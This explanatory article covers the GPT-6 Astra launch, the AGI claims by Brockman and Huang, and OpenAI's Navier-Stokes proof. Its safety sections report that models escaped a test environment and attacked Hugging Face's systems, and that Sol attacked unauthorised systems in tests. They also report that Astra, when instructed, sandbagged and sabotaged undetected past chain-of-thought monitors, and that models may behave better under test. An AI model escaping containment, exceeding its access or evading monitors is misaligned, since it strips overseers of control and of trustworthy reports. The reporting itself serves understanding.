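# The Navier-Stokes proof, the GPT-6 Astra launch and the AGI declarations of September 2026

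## Background: AGI, the companies and the Millennium Prize

GPT-6 Astra is an AI model that the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. That day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The same day Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

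OpenAI found the proof using an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and made it public only after Brockman and Huang had spoken. Brockman made his remark two days before the proof existed.

### How companies build and sell frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data, and in doing so picks up facts, languages and some ability to reason. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to the combination of the two stages, and that reinforcement learning was meant to teach the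 model to carry out longer and longer tasks.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists alignment as a third investment. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, an aligned model with permission to tidy one folder does not delete the folder next to it. Developers train models to be aligned, but they cannot yet guarantee the result.

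Few companies can pay for the computing power this requires. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI.

Companies usually use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, so the public judges a company's progress by a model that the company may already have surpassed. OpenAI was publishing mathematics by an internal version of Astra at the start of August, a month before anyone outside could buy access. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking skills might reach the level the company calls "critical". Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with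 paying customers to follow over the next days. On 28 August, six days before Astra came out, OpenAI started training the model that would find the Navier-Stokes proof.

Much of Astra's appeal lies in its use as an agent, an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no human input between them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take a wage statement, open the right software and fill in a draft tax return, one of the tasks OpenAI advertised for Astra. A developer can also run many agents at once and let them exchange messages, and OpenAI used about 10,000 of them on the Navier-Stokes problem.

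OpenAI, founded in 2015, sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and access to its models through an API, which lets other companies use the models in their own software. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models in the same two ways. The two companies compete closely, and proving a famous theorem is good advertising for either. Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI set Astra's price to match that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

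Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to AI companies, and it also invests in its customers. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of companies that buy from it, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). When OpenAI's models impress people, Nvidia can gain from both its chip sales and its investment.

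### What a claim of AGI amounts to

AGI has no agreed definition. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'* called it "a vague term" for the point at which AI performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Franzen, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The charter's definition is narrower because it covers only economically valuable work, and stricter because matching people is not enough. It is still open to interpretation. Someone who counts physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing, which are economically valuable, will reach a different verdict from someone who counts only work at a screen. "Outperform" could mean beating the average worker or the best one. Reporters also disagree on the wording. The Next Web gave the charter's version as "systems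 generally smarter than humans", which is a different test.

According to the same article, AGI has no independent test and no certifying regulator, so anyone can declare it at any time. Huang's September post was his second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

A company's claim to have reached AGI still has consequences. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so when its president says AGI is here, he is saying that the company has built what it exists to build. If a product on sale met the charter's definition, employers could in principle give it most of the work they now pay people to do, and a government that believed the claim would have reason to act quickly on jobs and safety. Investors and customers would also have reason to spend more, so it matters who makes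 the claim. No outside body judges whether a company has reached AGI, and the people best placed to say so often profit from the claim.

### The Millennium Prize and the proof checker

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, named seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. They included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the question of whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. Before September 2026 only one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman proved it and turned down the money. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result was the second, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted.

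Experts spent several years reading Perelman's argument before they accepted it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, can do part of that job in hours. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. The computer tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and accepts or rejects the whole proof. An author who cannot yet fill a gap may type "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the gap. A "sorry" count of zero means that no step remains unproven, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explained.

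Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, humans must still make sure that the statement in Lean is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. Suppose an author wants to show that every smooth flow stays smooth, but accidentally defines "flow" so that only still water qualifies. Lean would accept the proof because every step is correct, but the proof would establish the result only for still water.

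People have much less to check than they used to, though. They need to study the definitions and the final statement, but the computer can check the thousands of lines in between. They may still want to read those lines, because a Lean certificate doesn't show whether a proof is original or whether anyone can learn something from it.

### AI in mathematics before September 2026

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which fewer than 9 percent of contestants meet that standard. OpenAI graded the answers itself, as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported. Researchers studying fluids were using a different kind of AI, neural networks that they fit to one equation at a time. That September Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable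 Singularities*, searched for kinds of breakdown in fluid equations that earlier numerical work had mostly missed. One of the team, Javier Gómez-Serrano, later lectured on the Navier-Stokes problem. The lecture notes, *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, which went online in June 2026, describe such networks as good at finding candidates but unable, on their own, to prove anything about Navier-Stokes, and call AI-assisted discovery "still exploratory".

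By then general-purpose language models were advancing faster than that. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry (Fortune, 2026). Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture held that a map built from polynomials always has an inverse that is also built from polynomials, provided that a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* places the model's work on 19 July, during the football World Cup final. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date the announcement to 20 July, and independently confirmed the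 map that day in Isabelle, another proof checker. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by its internal version of Astra on problems open for at least a decade, all with Lean certificates. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work towards the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

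Mathematicians disagreed about how surprised to be. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg as saying that the Jacobian counterexample was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". Many worried more about the future of the profession. In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which called for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (among the highest honours in mathematics) in July, told Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that he feared the field was in jeopardy. Another medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, argued on 30 August that AI discoveries "risk decapitating entire fields" before those fields have developed. On 3 September, two days before OpenAI's agents had their proof, Terence Tao, also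 a Fields medallist, used Navier-Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could harm a subject. He called such a solution "an increasingly realistic scenario", but when asked about rumours said he knew of no actual progress. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects Duminil-Copin's and Tao's remarks.

### Dates in September 2026

Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published proofs about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Some accounts date this to 7 September and others to 8 September. The earlier date is right for the United States, but it was already 8 September in Europe. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster shared a statement about the proofs just before midnight on Monday 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. This is consistent with a copy of the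 company's posts on X, by OpenAI (2026), which carries the time 5:20 pm UTC on 8 September, early afternoon in New York.

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, according to both Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The dates of OpenAI's work on the proof come from the company's own chronology in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Of the responses later that week, the European Mathematical Society's statement (2026) is dated, but the date of an open letter from 25 Fields medallists comes from a single news report, Voss's *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

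| Date (US time) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets agents to work on the open ones | OpenAI |
| Thu 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited group; Brockman says "Welcome to the AGI era" | Axios |
| Thu 3 September | Tao publishes a case study on how an AI solution of Navier-Stokes could harm the field | eChai Ventures |
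| Sat 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a proof | OpenAI |
| Sun 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and discusses the result with Buckmaster | OpenAI, eChai Ventures |
| Sun 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for extreme caution | The Next Web |
| Sun 6 September | Huang writes "AGI has arrived" | The Next Web |
| Mon 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results | Quanta Magazine |
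| Tue 8 September | OpenAI announces the Navier-Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| Tue 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic and posts a warning | Axios, PBS News |
| Thu 10 September | The European Mathematical Society responds to the proof | European Mathematical Society |
| Fri 11 September | Twenty-five Fields medallists publish an open letter to AI companies | Voss |

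## The launch of GPT-6 Astra and two declarations of AGI, 3 to 7 September

OpenAI presented Astra mainly as a model that can operate a computer. Most earlier agents reached other software through connectors, pieces of code that programmers write separately for each application. Astra can look at the screen and use the same menus, buttons and forms as an office worker. According to Franzen, Brockman said at the press briefing on 3 September that the slow work of writing connectors had held the industry back, and that OpenAI had discussed an agent of this kind since its earliest days.

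Anthropic had already offered a test version of a computer-using agent in 2024, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, but few people had made such agents part of their working day. OpenAI argued that Astra was faster and made fewer mistakes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model carries out tasks in desktop software, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model.

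### What Astra does and how it scored

On its launch page, OpenAI said it expects people to use Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars, analyse data and test websites. Astra also writes software, and OpenAI changed how its coding agent, Codex, handles long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a big programming task fills it many times over. Whenever the window filled up, Codex used to replace the full record with a summary, which might leave out why an attempted repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can carry notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Astra can also ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer.

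OpenAI published two results about prime numbers with the launch. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped bring it down to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years.

The table gives a selection of the scores OpenAI published, with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 where OpenAI included them.

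| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline part) | Carry out tasks in desktop software | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Solve software engineering problems | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
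| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | 99.9% | 7.8% | – |
| ExploitBench | Turn known security flaws into working attacks | 100% | 78.5% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score over many tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

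The gains over Sol are very uneven. Astra went from almost nothing to almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3, but improved by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE. On the Artificial Analysis index, which averages over many skills, it barely beat its predecessor and trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. The foundation that runs the test measured 62.7 percent with its standard harness, according to The Next Web. (Some launch-day reports give 98.6 percent, a figure from the materials OpenAI sent to journalists in advance.)

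TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials had no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of how well models do the paid work of professionals. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval comes closest to measuring what Brockman claimed, because the company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

Astra's price per token matches Claude Fable 5's and is high compared with those of many rivals. Brockman argued that pricing by the token "doesn't make any sense" and that customers should care about the price per task. An expensive model that gets a job right the first time can cost less overall than a cheap one that needs dozens of attempts and a person to correct them. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI put Astra's cost per completed software engineering task about 57 percent below Sol's. ChatGPT subscribers got Astra within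 their existing allowances.

OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its restricted programme for cybersecurity work. A spokesperson told Forlini that the staged release would give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". But the main reason for caution was Astra's skill at hacking.

### The "Critical" cybersecurity rating

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Sol was rated "High" for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

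A model qualifies as Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days (security flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if, given only the goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned zero-days. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence by itself, because the test uses known flaws that may have been described in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. The gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because the test cut Sol off after 300 turns. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote on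 its launch page that Sol reached 11.5 percent with looser limits. During this test Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

Security experts then tested Astra, without the safeguards that customers get, on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

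These results make the rating believable, but OpenAI described only a browser and an operating system in detail, so outsiders cannot judge whether Astra meets the requirements of "many" and "all severity levels". OpenAI accepted delays to its flagship product because of the rating, which suggests that it took the danger seriously, but rating a model "Critical" also advertises how capable it is.

The rating required OpenAI to protect Astra inside the company as well as outside it. Staff paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety testing, the company encrypted saved copies of the model and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. New versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use.

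OpenAI introduced some of these measures after it lost control of two models, Sol and an unreleased one, during a hacking test in July. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. OpenAI gives the same date for the start of training on the model behind the Navier-Stokes proof.

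OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse more requests. It will review code for weaknesses and repair them, but will not write an attack to prove a weakness is real. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts and Sol 59 percent. OpenAI planned to give trusted defenders fewer restrictions over the following weeks. It also added software that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and can halt a task, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate jobs.

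OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, assigned the rating and approved its own safeguards.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

One of those safeguards got weaker with Astra. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI has other AI systems monitor this text as it appears. If a model writes that it plans to delete a log file to hide a mistake, the monitor can stop it. The method works only if the model writes down what it is planning.

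OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI said this was because Astra is better at controlling what it writes on simpler tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, it still seemed to struggle to hide its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

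Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide. They show that it can evade monitoring under some conditions, but give little indication of how often it would try unprompted. Other OpenAI results looked reassuring. In one test, OpenAI gave models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible and watched whether they would attack a nearby system they had no permission to access. Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's post two days earlier had put Sol's rate at 56 percent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

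OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model because of results like these. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers want to read a model's reasoning partly to catch such cases, so a decline in monitoring also makes good test scores harder to trust.

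Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch that the company would need stronger methods. He mentioned "activation monitoring", which means examining the numbers inside a model as it runs, and getting models to write out more of their reasoning. Axios reported that people in the field had spent the preceding days debating whether OpenAI's training methods could make Astra and later models harder to monitor.

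### Brockman's words and OpenAI's position

Brockman's remarks about AGI at the same briefing varied in confidence. Asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios. He told Forlini and other reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to think the AGI era had begun, and that it would also be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes his firmest remark, "I think we're there." He left it to readers "to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

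Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he offered this as his own view and invited others to disagree. "AGI era" is also a looser phrase than "AGI", since an era could begin with a model that falls short in some respects. Brockman said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. If so, there may be no single test that shows when a model has become AGI. His claim is also hard to check because he named no result that would have proved him wrong. He stressed computer use, saying OpenAI had built the first agent that could really work a computer in an extremely useful way.

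OpenAI did not officially make the claim. Its launch page called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and the term AGI appears there only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also distinguished the company's position from its president's. Franzen, however, attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, citing Brockman's closing words. Readers who saw only headlines could easily have mistaken Brockman's opinion for a company announcement.

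Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, as Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported. He still suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He emphasised what would come after Astra, telling Axios (2026) the day before the launch that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI was already training one stronger model.

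Pachocki was more worried. In an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, he argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web. Brockman, Altman and Pachocki could all be right, since a model could be good enough to count as AGI while its makers were still unready for the next one. But within four days of the launch, OpenAI's leaders had called for both a celebration and extreme caution, and the company had not adopted a shared position on whether AGI had arrived.

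### What a declaration of AGI changed in contract and law

A year earlier, Brockman's remark could have started a financial dispute with Microsoft. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were originally set to end when OpenAI's board decided the company had reached AGI. The arrangement was meant to prevent any one investor from controlling the most powerful systems, but it gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

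Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, traced what became of the clause. At one stage the companies agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to earn $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they gave a panel of experts the job of deciding whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and under the terms OpenAI announced that month, it would keep doing so until the panel verified AGI. A claim by an OpenAI executive could therefore not by itself have ended the payments, though it might have led the company to call in the panel. As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies said the definition and the process had not changed.

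OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the link two months later. Under the agreement OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026, it pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now get licences too. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, as did Quartz (2026), which reported that the percentage was 20%.

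By September, whether Astra counted as AGI made no difference to what OpenAI owed Microsoft, which rules out avoiding payments as a motive for Brockman's statement. Executives could also use the term more safely, because Microsoft had lost its main reason to object and no panel would test the claim.

The declaration had no legal effect in the United States either. A presidential order from June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or approval. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Brockman told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes. He meant this as reassurance, but The Next Web pointed out that the government had no approval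 to withhold. OpenAI would have been free to release Astra even if officials had found a serious problem and asked for a fix.

The European Union has stronger powers, but they apply only once a model is on the market, so the European Commission did not have to approve Astra before Europeans could use it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which people can use for many kinds of task. The Commission may do so if a company's documents do not show whether it is following the rules, or if a panel of scientists warns of a risk. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

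The Act does require some paperwork from companies that sell such models. OpenAI published a summary of Astra's training data, which gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI would have had the same duty even if Brockman had never mentioned AGI. In both jurisdictions the rules depend on a model's capabilities, its risks and its developer's disclosures, and an executive's opinion that it has reached AGI has no legal weight.

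### Huang's post and the charge that he was selling chips

On Sunday 6 September Huang congratulated OpenAI in a post on X, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) printed in full. The post opens with Astra's training on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and continues: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." (OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons before it answers, in September 2024.) Huang added that "400K GPUs" were "coming online next". By Monday morning the post had more than 10 million views.

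Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Unlike Brockman, Huang did not present his statement as a personal impression or allow for other views. He also did not define AGI or cite a test.

Taken literally, Huang's "100K+" could mean 100,000 NVLink72 racks, or 7.2 million chips at 72 GPUs per rack. The Next Web thought it far more likely that he meant 100,000 chips in about 1,400 racks, and OpenAI's own figure for the training run supports this. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had posted a figure of 300,000 and then deleted it. Huang did not say when the next 400,000 chips would begin operating, where they would go or who would pay for them.

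Huang had made much the same announcement in March on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an American interviewer. Tom's Guide used his words as the title of its article, *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. He at least had a standard for AGI then, which according to Roytburg was the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reported that he also said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, although not Nvidia.

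The September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build one in theory, but that the idea would remain "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, did it. Fox Business reported that Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional exams across many fields. An AI model could pass every such exam and still be unable to run a business. On Nvidia's last earnings call before the launch, TechSpot reported, Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

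These standards are so different that Huang's statements cannot all report the same discovery. If his standard stayed the same, either he was wrong in March or Astra did not bring AGI in September. He might have raised it in between, but he did not say so.

Several commentators concluded that Huang was advertising. TechSpot made the accusation in its headline, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* complained that the celebration felt like an attempt to sell the next generation of chips. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, owns a stake in OpenAI and expects to sell far more hardware. Huang gave the size of the next batch in the same post.

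Huang would gain from announcing AGI whether or not it had arrived, which is a good reason not to treat his word as evidence. A supporter, the cryptocurrency executive Hunter Horsley, called him the "most credible referee". Horsley has a point, since Huang deals with all the leading AI companies and understands what their systems cost to build. But a referee should have no financial stake in the result, and Nvidia earns more whenever one of its customers decides to build a bigger model.

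Huang could be right about Astra even though he has something to sell, a point The Next Web made while detailing Nvidia's financial interests. The training figure and four-year timeline in his post were broadly accurate. A critic who wants to refute "AGI has arrived" still has to choose a definition and show where Astra falls short of it. The more serious weakness of the September post is that Huang chose no definition, so critics had no definite claim to refute.

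American markets reopened on Tuesday 8 September after a holiday weekend, and Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends much more on OpenAI's success than Nvidia does, rose 15 percent. Luria thought that Astra had impressed investors but that they considered Nvidia too large to gain much from one more good model.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that share prices are a poor guide to beliefs about AGI, because competition or fear of disaster could push them down even if the technology worked. He preferred real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and rates would rise. His rule of thumb was that each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real rates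 by about one point. Real rates had climbed three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributed some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, had found that long-term US government bond yields usually fall slightly around major model releases and stay lower for weeks. Halperin took this to mean that investors had, on average, expected more from the models.

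## The Navier-Stokes proof announced on 8 September

On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a question about moving fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, even though its energy stays limited throughout.

The proof concerns the idealised fluid described by the Navier-Stokes equations, which can be divided forever, whereas water and air consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. Engineers and forecasters can keep using the equations for aircraft, weather and blood flow, and Quanta Magazine saw no immediate practical consequences. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations always give a sensible answer, even for an idealised fluid.

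### The equations

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to every small parcel of a fluid. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, gives them for a fluid that nobody can compress. In compact notation they read:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

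div u = 0

The unknowns are the velocity u, which gives the fluid's speed and direction at every point x and time t, and the pressure p.

The left side of the first equation is a parcel's acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point. The term (u · ∇)u is the change due to the parcel moving to a place where the flow is different. Water in a river, for example, speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch, even if the current at each point never changes. Most of the problem's difficulty comes from this second term. Velocity appears in it twice, so doubling the velocity everywhere makes the term four times as large.

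The right side lists the forces. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low. The term νΔu is friction, which pulls each parcel's velocity towards the average of its neighbours' velocities. The viscosity ν, which is greater for honey than for water, sets the strength of this friction. The last term, f, is called forcing and represents a push from outside, such as from gravity or a propeller.

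The second equation, div u = 0, means that as much fluid flows into any region as out of it. If the flow squeezes a parcel in one direction, the parcel must stretch in another. Setting ν to zero removes the friction and gives the Euler equations.

### Blow-up, and why limited energy does not prevent it

A much simpler equation, y' = y², shows how a quantity can become infinite in a finite time. The rate at which y grows is the square of y. If y starts at y0, the solution is y0/(1 − y0·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/y0. Starting from 1, y reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no value at t = 1. In exponential growth, y' = y, the growth rate only equals y, so y becomes enormous but never infinite in a finite time.

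Friction can stop runaway growth. In y' = y² − νy, a starting value below ν decays to zero, while one above ν still blows up. Fefferman records a similar result already known for fluids, that a flow which starts gently enough stays smooth forever, and also that any smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. A flow is smooth if its velocity can be differentiated any number of times, so it has no jumps or kinks. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts violently would stay smooth beyond that short time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a weaker sense that allows breakdowns, but he did not show whether breakdowns ever happen.

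With no outside force, a fluid's total energy of motion can never rise, because friction turns it into heat and nothing replaces it. But this does not limit the speed at any one point, since a tiny volume can move very fast with very little energy.

If u(x, t) solves the Navier-Stokes equations, so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive number λ, provided the pressure and force are rescaled to match. With λ = 2, the new flow has the same pattern at half the size, moves twice as fast and evolves in a quarter of the time. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become eight times larger, so friction is no more effective at slowing the small flow than the large one. The energy is the square of the speed added up over the volume. The squared speed is four times larger and the volume eight times smaller, so the energy halves. For general λ, the energy is multiplied by 1/λ.

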